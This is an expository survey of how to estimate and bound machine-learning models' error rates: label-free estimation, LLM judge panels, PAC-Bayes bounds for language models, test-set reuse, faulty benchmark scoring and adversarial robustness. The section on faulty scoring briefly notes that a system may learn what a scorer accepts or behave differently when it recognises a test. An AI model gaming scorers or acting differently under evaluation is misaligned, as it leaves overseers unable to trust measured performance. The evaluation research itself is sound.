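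The decomposition doesn't show which class is which, because swapping the labels leaves the unlabelled data unchanged. The method therefore chooses the matching of classes to labels with the lowest risk, which Steinhardt and Liang call the optimistic risk. The optimistic risk equals the true risk if the model is at least roughly aligned with the correct labels.

The number of unlabelled examples needed for an error of ε is of order 1/ε². It also grows with the number of classes, roughly as the cube in practice, but doesn't depend on the number of features or parameters. It becomes infinite if the views contain no information about the label, since the true labels could then be anything.

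### A two-class example

Suppose three classifiers label patients as ill (1) or healthy (−1), half the patients are ill, and each classifier is equally accurate on both groups. For a classifier with accuracy p, let b = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a perfect classifier. If errors are independent given the true label, the correlation between classifiers i and j is

c_ij = b_i b_j.

Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75% give b values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Each correlation is just the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so it can be measured without labels. Working backwards,

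b₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

So b₁ is 0.8 or −0.8, and the first classifier's accuracy is 90% or 10%. This ambiguity is the two-class form of the labelling problem, and assuming that the classifiers are more accurate than chance resolves it. The same calculation recovers accuracies of 80% and 75% for the others.

Suppose the first two classifiers learned from similar data and tend to miss the same unusual patients. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they are wrong together on 5% of patients instead of 2%. This raises their correlation from 0.48 to 0.60 and leaves the other two correlations unchanged. The estimated accuracies become 94.7%, 83.5% and 72.4%, which are too high for the two classifiers that share errors and too low for the one that errs independently.

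The correlations don't reveal the mistake, because three independent classifiers with accuracies of 94.7%, 83.5% and 72.4% would have the same correlations. In this example, they would also produce each combination of predictions as often as the actual classifiers do, so more unlabelled data wouldn't help.

Real classifiers are rarely equally accurate on both classes, and when they aren't, the product rule fails even if their errors are independent given the label. Suppose half the patients are ill, and two classifiers never err on healthy patients but each misses 40% of the ill ones. Each is wrong 20% of the time overall, but they are wrong together 8% of the time, not 4%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for confusing independence given the label with independence overall. The full method avoids this mistake by using three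 classifiers and estimating seven unknowns: the share of ill patients and each classifier's accuracy on each class. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) writes the frequencies of the eight combinations of predictions in terms of these unknowns. Because the frequencies add up to 1, only seven of them are free, which leaves none to test the independence assumption.

Adding a fourth classifier makes it possible to test whether the classifiers err independently. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) solves the equations for different trios and compares the results. If the fourth classifier is 70% accurate and errs independently of the others, the trio of first, third and fourth classifiers gives an estimate of 90% for the first classifier's accuracy, whereas the original trio gave 94.7%. This discrepancy suggests that some of the classifiers share errors.

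But this test misses errors that all the classifiers share in the same way. Suppose the classifiers all detect whether a patient looks frail, and make their mistakes in doing so independently, while frailty matches the disease 80% of the time. The estimates from all the trios then agree, but they measure how accurately the classifiers detect frailty. A classifier that seems 90% accurate is right about the disease only 74% of the time, and adding more classifiers of the same kind doesn't reveal this.

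### The experiment and Steinhardt's later verdict

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered so that the assumption had to hold. For each image, they chose a digit, picked three pictures of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. They dimmed each pixel by an amount that depended on its distance from the centre and on a distortion level between 0 and 10. They trained a model on 10,000 undistorted images and estimated its risk at each level from 10,000 unlabelled ones. The estimates were accurate, and an extra optimisation step improved them slightly.

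They also used the estimated risk to adapt the model to the distorted images. At small distortions the adapted model did worse than the original, probably in part because the original had little room to improve and adaptation adds estimation errors. At large distortions it did much better than the original and nearly matched a model trained on labelled images with the same distortion. Adapting a model takes more data than estimating its risk, by a factor roughly equal to the model's number of parameters. With only 300 labelled training images, adaptation still generally worked, but the results varied more.

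The experiment shows that the equations can be solved in practice when the views are independent, but not how often views are independent. In an ordinary picture of a digit, a slanted or thick stroke affects all three sets of pixels, so the views are dependent. The paper allows views that are independent only within subclasses, such as different ways of writing a 4, provided the views distinguish the subclasses. It calls the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of the framework and leaves open whether the risk can be estimated when the views are slightly dependent.

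Steinhardt said in 2021 that the statistical assumptions were "not really reasonable", which made the method far too brittle in practice. The two-class example suggests why, since three percentage points of extra shared error are enough to make the guarantee wrong, even though it covers test data that have nothing in common with the training data. The method makes so few other assumptions that everything it infers about the labels depends on independence.

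### Agreement between neural networks

Later researchers mostly gave up independence and looked for regularities in how trained networks behave. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied hundreds of image classifiers on pairs of data sets, one from the original distribution and one from a shifted one. On many pairs, a network's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on the shifted data along a straight line. They found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually follow almost the same line, which gives a simple procedure:

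1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the original distribution.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees, on the original data and on the shifted data.
3. Fit a line that predicts agreement on the shifted data from agreement on the original data.
4. Apply the line to each network's original accuracy.

The line is straight on the probit scale, which converts a percentage to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs therefore has a predicted probit value of 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19 on foggy ones, which is an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

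A refined version also uses each network's own agreement rates. On eight data sets where the line held, its estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. They were off by about 5 points on images of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras, two data sets where the line didn't hold. The networks don't have to err independently. Estimates made from successive snapshots of a single network during training were off by an average of 2.2 points on one data set and 3.6 on another.

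Users can check without labels whether agreement follows a line, an advantage over the three-view method. But the link between agreement and accuracy is an observation about neural networks, and Baek and colleagues found that the agreement and accuracy lines don't match for other kinds of classifier. Agreement rates also can't reveal a change in what the labels mean.

### Bounds from a critic

An estimate that is accurate on average may still be far too optimistic for one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore aim for an upper bound on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the increase in disagreement from the original data to the new data. If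 the critic's labels were the true ones, the model's error would rise by exactly this amount.

Suppose the model errs on 5% of the original data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the original data and 25% of the new data. The discrepancy is 22 points, so the bound on the model's error on the new data is 27% plus an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 examples from each source and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 points. With only 68 new examples, as in some of the data sets they used, it is at least 18 points.

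The bound holds if the true labels increase the model's error by no more than the critic's labels would. The critic is a linear classifier that works on the network's internal features or outputs, so this is a worst-case analysis over simple labelling rules. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chooses the true labels to make the model fail, so some simple critic's labels should increase the error at least as much. They say the condition is likely to fail when the training method deliberately makes the network represent the old and new data similarly, because the critic then has little difference between them to use.

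Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed in *ODD* that where the old and new data overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the model. Their version ignores disagreement on new examples that resemble old ones. This further assumes that the model does no worse on the overlapping part of the new data than on the overlapping part of the old data. The table gives their comparison over many data sets, leaving out models trained to make old and new data look alike. "Safe" is the share of cases in which the true accuracy was at least as high as the predicted accuracy.

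| Method | Average error (points) | Safe | Average error when too optimistic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of the model | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Critic | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| Critic, ignoring overlap | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

Thresholded confidence, which counts the predictions above a confidence level chosen on the original data, comes closest on average but is too optimistic in 71% of cases. A prediction of 0% accuracy would always be safe, so how far a prediction is from the true accuracy matters too. The critic's bounds are loose but far from trivial, and when they fail, they miss by only a small amount. For models trained to make old and new data look alike, the share of safe predictions falls to 75% for the original critic and 73% for the newer version.

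Both methods assume that one labelling rule fits the old and new data. Without that assumption, the bound needs an extra term, the combined error λ that also limited testable learning under distribution shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimating λ generally requires labels from the new data.

By 2026, the field had not found a way to avoid these assumptions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes existing estimators as mainly empirical rules of thumb, and criticises them for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose predictions are least reliable after a shift. It adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most work makes strong assumptions about the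 source of the shift, and considers cases where the population changes and the data also contain faults.

### Panels of language models

The three-view method has recently returned as a way to evaluate large language models used as judges. Developers often use these judges to grade the answers of other models, and combine the verdicts of several judges by majority vote. If the judges' errors were independent given the quality of the answer, the equations above would give each judge's accuracy without any human grading.

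There is strong evidence that models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that two models with no publicly known connection did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, so using them as judges may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

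Repeated judgments from one model aren't independent either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined 52,500 judgments from seven models and found that repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated. A statistical model that assumed independence gave biased and overconfident estimates.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to model the shared errors. They assume that judges respond both to an answer's quality and to other hidden factors, such as its length. Their method first estimates which judges remain dependent after accounting for these factors. For some kinds of data, it then sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given quality and the other factors, and applies tensor decomposition to the groups. On 12 public benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other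 ways of combining verdicts.

This weakens the independence assumption but makes the labelling problem harder, since the method must also identify which hidden factor represents quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that explains most of the agreement among the judges. If length influences every judge's ratings more than correctness does, that factor will be length. They suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default is doubtful.

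*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes no statistical assumptions. If two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30 of them, one judge is wrong each time, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. A user who requires 90% accuracy then knows that at least one judge falls short. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to larger panels, and the resulting alarm never goes off by mistake. But if the judges agree on all 100 answers, the alarm does not go off even though they may all be wrong, so the method can prove that a judge falls short of the required accuracy but cannot prove that any judge meets it.

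A few labels avoid most of these difficulties. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 correctly labelled cases, chosen at random from the new distribution, are enough to estimate a model's error rate to within 6.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds for any model chosen beforehand and any change in distribution, and the margin is smaller than the average error of every method in the table. For panels of judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that it is usually better to use a limited number of labels to calibrate the whole panel than to select its most accurate members.

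Labels can be expensive, for instance when each one requires a biopsy, so a hospital might use unlabelled data only to decide when to pay for labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor for this purpose. It uses disagreement between models to detect that performance has deteriorated, but does not estimate by how much. Its guarantees against false alarms and missed failures also depend on assumptions about the shift.

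## Benchmark scores and generalisation bounds for neural networks

A hospital can estimate a model's error rate by labelling 500 of its own cases, which then serve as a small benchmark. Learning theorists usually use the training data and training procedure instead to derive a bound on the trained network's error rate on new data. For neural networks, these generalisation bounds are hard to obtain and nearly always looser than a test score. But a test score depends on assumptions about the test that people seldom state.

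### What a test set proves

Suppose a model is complete before anyone draws the test examples, and the examples are i.i.d. from the distribution in which people will use it. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on n such examples differs from its risk by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. If 1,000 models are finished beforehand and scored on the same test, the union bound replaces 2/δ with 2,000/δ, and with 95% confidence all 1,000 scores are simultaneously within 2.3 points of their true values. For a million models, the margin is 3.0 points.

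When errors are rare, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses this calculation to find the highest true error rate at which a model would still have a probability of at least δ of making as few test errors as it did. For 300 errors in 10,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is 3.3%, compared with 4.2% from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality.

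### Covering every network that training could return

When training chooses a network from the data, the union bound has to cover the whole class, so it gives weak guarantees for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had 471,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are about 2^(15 million) possible networks of this shape, and the union bound allows the risk to exceed the training error by about 975 percentage points.

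The VC dimension doesn't help because for neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, so a bound based on it needs more training examples than weights. Even a first layer of 72 units, each connected to all 784 pixels of an image, has 56,448 weights, more than the number of training images.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones to test whether training explores only a small and simple part of the class of functions a network can represent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network with 1.6 million weights fitted the true labels perfectly and classified 89% of the test images correctly. With random labels, the same kind of network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.8% on the test images, about what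 guessing achieves. On the much larger ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues left the training settings unchanged, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels.

The experiment shows that one type of bound cannot give a useful guarantee for these networks. Bounds of this type add to the training error a penalty that depends on the class of networks, the training algorithm and the images, but not on the labels. With random labels, the training error is 0 and the true error is 90%, so the penalty must be at least 90 percentage points for the bound to hold. The penalty is the same with the true labels, so the bound is again at least 90%, although the network errs on only 11% of test images. Bounds based on VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity (which measures how well a class can fit random labels) and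 on uniform stability (how much an algorithm's output can change when one example changes) are all of this type.

Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, doesn't solve the problem with these bounds. Removing two common methods of this kind lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89% to 86%. With one of the two in use, some networks still fitted random labels, though another no longer could. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle for the classical account as a learning algorithm that generalises well without a simple model class.

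Zhang and colleagues also describe a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 55,000 digit images, this network would have 110,784 weights, and every network in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments had at least 326,000.

### Charging only for the network that training found

In the union bound, every rule gets an equal share of δ, the permitted chance of failure. The shares can also be unequal. Give each rule h a probability P(h) before seeing the data, and let it use the share P(h)δ. Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule, added up over all of them, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

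R_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where m is the number of training examples and L_S(h) is the training error. The penalty now depends on which network training returns. If P gives a network with an L-bit description the probability 2^(−L), then ln(1/P(h)) is L ln 2. With 55,000 examples, a network that fits into 1,000 bits has a penalty of 8 percentage points, and one that needs 100,000 bits has a penalty of 79.

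PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a randomised network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)), apart from a small logarithmic term. If many weights can vary without affecting the predictions, Q can be wide, and the divergence is much smaller than the length of a description that gives every weight exactly.

Dziugaite and Roy looked for such a distribution by the following procedure:

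1. Choose random starting weights, and centre P on them before using the data.
2. Train the network from this starting point in the usual way.
3. Replace each trained weight with a normal distribution, and adjust all the centres and spreads to make the bound as small as possible.
4. Sample 150,000 sets of weights from the result to estimate its training error, and calculate the bound.

Centring P on the starting weights makes the bound penalise only how far training moved the weights, not their random starting values. The table shows three networks trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels.

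| Weights | Labels | KL(Q‖P) | Test error of the randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 471,000 | True | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 832,000 | True | 6,534 | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2,384,000 | True | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 472,000 | Random | 201,131 | 50.3% | Vacuous (over 100%) |

The divergence in the first row is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. Two networks of almost the same size have very different divergences, depending on whether there was anything to learn, so Zhang and colleagues' argument does not apply to this bound. The bound is still several times the true error, while a bound from held-out images is about 3%.

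It also applies only to the randomised network. Many later bounds similarly cover only a simplified version of a network, rather than the one people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that a bound for the language model Llama 2 covers a version with its weights rounded to two bits, and may not hold for the original.

Bazinet and colleagues bound a network's risk indirectly, using a second model, the surrogate, that is simple enough to have a good bound. The original network can err only where the surrogate errs or where the two disagree, so its risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus their rate of disagreement. Estimating the disagreement requires fresh examples but no labels. For a standard image network with a measured error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, a PAC-Bayes surrogate gives a bound of 28.1%, and a surrogate with a short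 description gives 35.1%. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gives about 4 × 10^21%.

Their best result, 17.4%, is the tightest bound in the comparison. It comes from training the surrogate on a random part of the training data and testing it on the rest, so it is itself a test-set bound with an allowance for disagreement. The description-based bound also depends heavily on data that is not counted in the bound. The surrogate had already been trained on half the training set, and the part of the surrogate that was counted took up about 30 bytes and hardly improved its performance.

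### Bounds for language models

A bound is non-vacuous if it is below the largest possible loss or, by a stricter standard, below the loss from guessing. The table compares bounds for small language models with the models' measured losses. The results for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) come from *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). The others are Bazinet and colleagues' results for classifying product reviews as positive or negative, measured by a version of the Huber loss with a maximum of 0.18.

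| Model and task | Measured | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, next token (bits) | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, next token (bits) | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| DistilBERT, reviews (Huber loss) | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2, reviews (Huber loss) | 0.010 | 0.152 | 0.08 |

A loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to choosing among 165 equally likely tokens. The bound for GPT-2 Small only guarantees that the model does as well as someone choosing among 29,000 tokens out of about 50,000. The bound for GPT-2 on reviews is below the maximum, but a model that answers "50% positive" to every review has a loss of 0.08 and also satisfies it. By that measure the guarantee is trivial. (For both review models, a separate bound on the error rate is below 50%.)

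Fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a new task, gives much tighter bounds. The original model existed before the new data, so P can include it without lengthening the description, which only has to cover the change. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that modify them. An extreme version, TinyLoRA, can reduce the trainable part to a few numbers.

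Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to a model with four billion weights that learns from automatically checked answers. They first train a large LoRA modification, then train a TinyLoRA version to imitate it, and round each number in the TinyLoRA version to one of five values. The first stage does not loosen the bound, because the penalty for complexity depends only on the length of the final description. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy of the final model, and above the accuracy of the original model. Imitation and rounding reduce the accuracy to between 84% and 97% of the larger version's.

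Zhu and colleagues had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks per domain. Running the model on all of them would take a lot of compute, so they estimated its training accuracy from 4,096 tasks, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. A test-set bound using 4,096 fresh tasks would have needed a total margin of only 1.9 points.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. Their most compact modification to an eight-billion-weight judge takes up 80 bits. On a data set of 300,567 examples, their bounds on the error rate range from 16.9% to 22.6% across five judges. Nearly all of each bound is the judge's error on the training examples, since by the same formula even a 528-bit modification adds only about two percentage points. Ordinary LoRA modifications need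 between 0.8 and 28 million bits and give vacuous bounds on every data set.

Lamb and colleagues argue that such bounds are useful when labelled data are scarce, because developers don't have to set any aside for testing. A calculation for their smallest data set, with 792 examples, makes this doubtful. If a judge with an 80-bit modification errs on 10% of the examples, the bound on its error rate is about 27%. Holding back 100 examples and finding ten errors would give a limit of 16.4% and leave 692 for training. They argue more convincingly that a test score doesn't show which properties of a model make it generalise, whereas their bounds varied much more closely with the length of the description than with the size of the judge.

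For models trained from scratch, the description must include everything the model has learned. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) rounded the weights to four bits each to obtain bounds for models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process instead. A "student" model proposes random training texts, a "teacher" model trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. The code records only the chosen text's number in the list of proposals. Anyone with the code can repeat the process and reconstruct the student. When the two models nearly agree, almost any proposal is acceptable, so recording the choice takes few bits.

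The resulting codes need close to one bit per weight. In the formula that Qiu and colleagues use, the guaranteed loss exceeds the training loss by

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where C is the code length per training token, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With 50,000 possible tokens, going from four bits per weight to one reduces this gap from at least 2.9 bits per token to at least 0.9. The guarantee holds for the student and not for the teacher, and it concerns the prediction of text, not the truth of the model's answers.

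Developers would test a model on fresh text rather than rely on this bound, but the bound explains why performance improves with size, when a bound based on the number of weights would suggest the opposite. At equal loss, larger models have shorter codes, and the code length per weight falls as models grow, so the bound also improves with size.

### Reusing the test set

The margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models holds only if all of them are finished before any is tested. Developers usually test a model, look at the score, change the model and test again. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that a predictor built with knowledge of earlier test results is no longer independent of the test data, which appears to invalidate the guarantee.

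An extreme example shows how large the damage can be. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin tosses, so nobody can expect to answer more than half of any new questions correctly. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers and sees each score. The scores differ from 50% by about half a percentage point. The contestant flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to 50.4%, and then submits the majority answer to each question, which scores about 60%.

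The contestant used each score to decide whether to reverse one list, so the final submission could have been any of 2^1,000 possibilities. The union bound must cover all of them, which widens the margin from 2.3 points to 18.7.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates the same effect with an analyst who uses the same held-out data to select promising variables and to test a classifier built from them. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem. The paper's remedy is to let the analyst use the held-out data only through a procedure that reports the result on the training data unless the held-out result is clearly different, in which case it reports the held-out result with random noise added. Because the analyst learns little about the held-out data this way, they can be reused many times.

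In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the theory allows. Kaggle runs machine-learning contests in which entrants see their scores on one test set, but a second, hidden test set decides the winner. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study compared the two scores in about a hundred of these contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best training settings, which also choose by repeated testing. In about 60% of these searches, the final choice did no worse on new data than any earlier choice.

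Kaggle's entrants were trying to solve the problem, not to extract the answers from their scores, and a sensible change to a model usually helps on new data too. The contests therefore don't show that a test set remains reliable when someone tries to exploit it. A language model's score can be inflated more easily, because its training data may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. Such overlap would also invalidate a bound like Lamb and colleagues', which requires that the original model not depend on the data used for the bound.

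### A new test set for an old benchmark

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that existing classifiers were less accurate on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the most heavily used image benchmarks, than on the original test sets. The researchers built the new sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could.

Reuse of the old test set does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. It should have affected later models most, because their developers had more chances to adapt to the old images, but those models had the smallest drops. Each percentage point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers could not handle the difference. They also found that the scores of even the best classifiers depend heavily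 on small details of how people clean the data.

The i.i.d. assumption failed here even though people were deliberately trying to reproduce the same distribution. Most users of a benchmark have inputs from a different source. Their error rate can still be bounded if one knows what fraction of their inputs are of a new kind. Suppose a model errs on 3% of a benchmark, and 10% of a user's inputs are unlike anything in it while the rest follow the same distribution. The user's error rate could then be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. Robustness benchmarks, which use deliberately altered inputs, measure some of these additional errors, but only for alterations their designers thought of.

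Generalisation bounds depend on the same assumption. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if the model that the judge monitors, its instructions or the mix of questions changes. Zhu and colleagues consider the case where the user has labelled examples from the new distribution. The description of the model then no longer appears in their formula, which reduces to the ordinary test-set bound.

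### Faulty tasks and scoring

The test-set bound applies to the score that the scoring rule assigns, even if that rule is wrong. Suppose that 6% of a benchmark's tasks have a fault that makes the scorer reject every correct solution. A perfect system then scores 94%. Systems that solve 90% and 99% of tasks score 84.6% and 93.1%, so the better one appears to fail nearly 7% of tasks instead of 1%. A larger benchmark with the same share of faults has a smaller sampling error, but the error from faulty scoring stays the same.

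Very high scores on such a benchmark are a warning sign. To score 97%, a system must pass at least half of the faulty tasks, where the scorer rejects correct solutions. Such a system may have seen the expected answers in training or learned what the scorer accepts.

Scoring rules for language models can misjudge answers in many ways. In Zhu and colleagues' general-knowledge tasks, an answer counts as correct only if the model puts it inside a particular formatting command and it matches the reference exactly, so a correct answer in another format counts as an error. In their database tasks, a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. A query with a logical mistake can pass if the mistake doesn't change the result on that database, and a correct query fails if the reference is wrong.

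The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and handles its replies. Zhu and colleagues let the model query the database for up to five turns before it answers. The same model might score differently with one turn or with twenty. Each score would be accurate for its own setup, but a user with another harness can't rely on any of them. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it.

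### Rankings and error rates

Defenders of benchmarks can give a good answer to many of these objections, because the ranking of models usually holds on new test data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) makes this point about both the ImageNet replication and the Kaggle study. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new ImageNet images as on the old ones, and public Kaggle scores predicted the order on the secret test sets very well.

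Rankings should be more stable than error rates, partly because models are compared on the same questions. Suppose two models each err on about 10% of 10,000 questions. If each model were tested on a separate set of questions, chance alone would give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. If they are tested on the same set, and one model is right and the other wrong on 4% of the questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.20 points, because the other questions affect both scores equally. Harder images or faulty tasks also tend to lower all the scores together.

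A stable ranking is enough for a researcher to judge whether a new training method is better than an old one, and much of the progress in machine learning has come from such comparisons. But a hospital needs to know how often the best model will be wrong about its own patients, which can't be read from a ranking.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without such a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.0003, so a service that answers a million questions a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

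If a model passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it fails at most once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests typical of real use, with no failures. If the model fails and the developers correct it, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different model. Testers can find failures faster by searching for inputs that cause them, but the number they find this way doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet such inputs.

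The same difficulty is worse for bounds computed from training data. If a judge with one of Lamb and colleagues' 80-bit modifications made no errors on all 300,567 training examples, their formula would allow an error rate of up to about 240 in a million. If the judge made no errors on the same number of fresh test examples, the limit would be 10 in a million.

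## Image classifiers: measured and certified robustness

When someone deliberately searches for a classifier's failures, the important question is whether any exist. Researchers have studied this question most closely for image classifiers, because a change too small for people to see can make an ordinary neural network misclassify an image. In this field, benchmarks and proofs address the same worst-case question of whether a classifier keeps its answer under every small change to an image.

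### Which changes count

A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values, three for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Two definitions of a small change are common. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may alter every value by up to 8 steps. Under an ℓ2 limit of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes must not exceed r when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With r = 1, the attacker can change one value by 255 steps or 100 values by about 25 steps each.

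Let Δ be the set of allowed changes. The robust accuracy of a classifier h is the share of test images x, with true label y, for which

h(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

This is the worst case over changes to each image, averaged over the images, so applying the result to other images still requires the i.i.d. assumption.

The definition requires the right answer because a constant answer is easy to achieve. A classifier that labels every picture a cat always gives the same answer, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories, is 10%. The choice of Δ matters just as much, because an attacker who may alter every value by half the scale can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then be robustly right about pictures from two different categories, so the best possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to the 10% that the cat classifier achieves.

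### Measuring robustness by attack

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, search Δ for a change that makes the network's loss as large as possible, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Adjust the network so that it classifies the altered images correctly.
4. Go back to step 1 with the next batch.

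If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment needs roughly eleven times the usual computing.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. Some attacks use the network's internal workings and others use only its outputs. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a harmful change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true value for the test images.

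The limit has often turned out to be too high. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences. On RobustBench, four published defences from 2019 and 2020 have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less on CIFAR-10, barely above the 0% of an undefended network. AutoAttack can also miss failures. One entry's accuracy was 71.28% against AutoAttack, but only 64.20% against image changes computed on the network the entry was built from. Another scored 75.28%, which would have ranked it first, but an attack designed for its unusual components lowered the figure to 73.10% and its rank to second.

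An early version of the leaderboard's home page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, explains why the leaderboard still relies on a standard collection of attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, whereas the standard ones estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts.

### Certifying robustness with noise

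Cohen and colleagues wanted to end this contest between attackers and defenders with a proof. Their method, randomised smoothing, turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Output the class that f chose most often.
4. From the share p of copies in that class, calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter g's answer.

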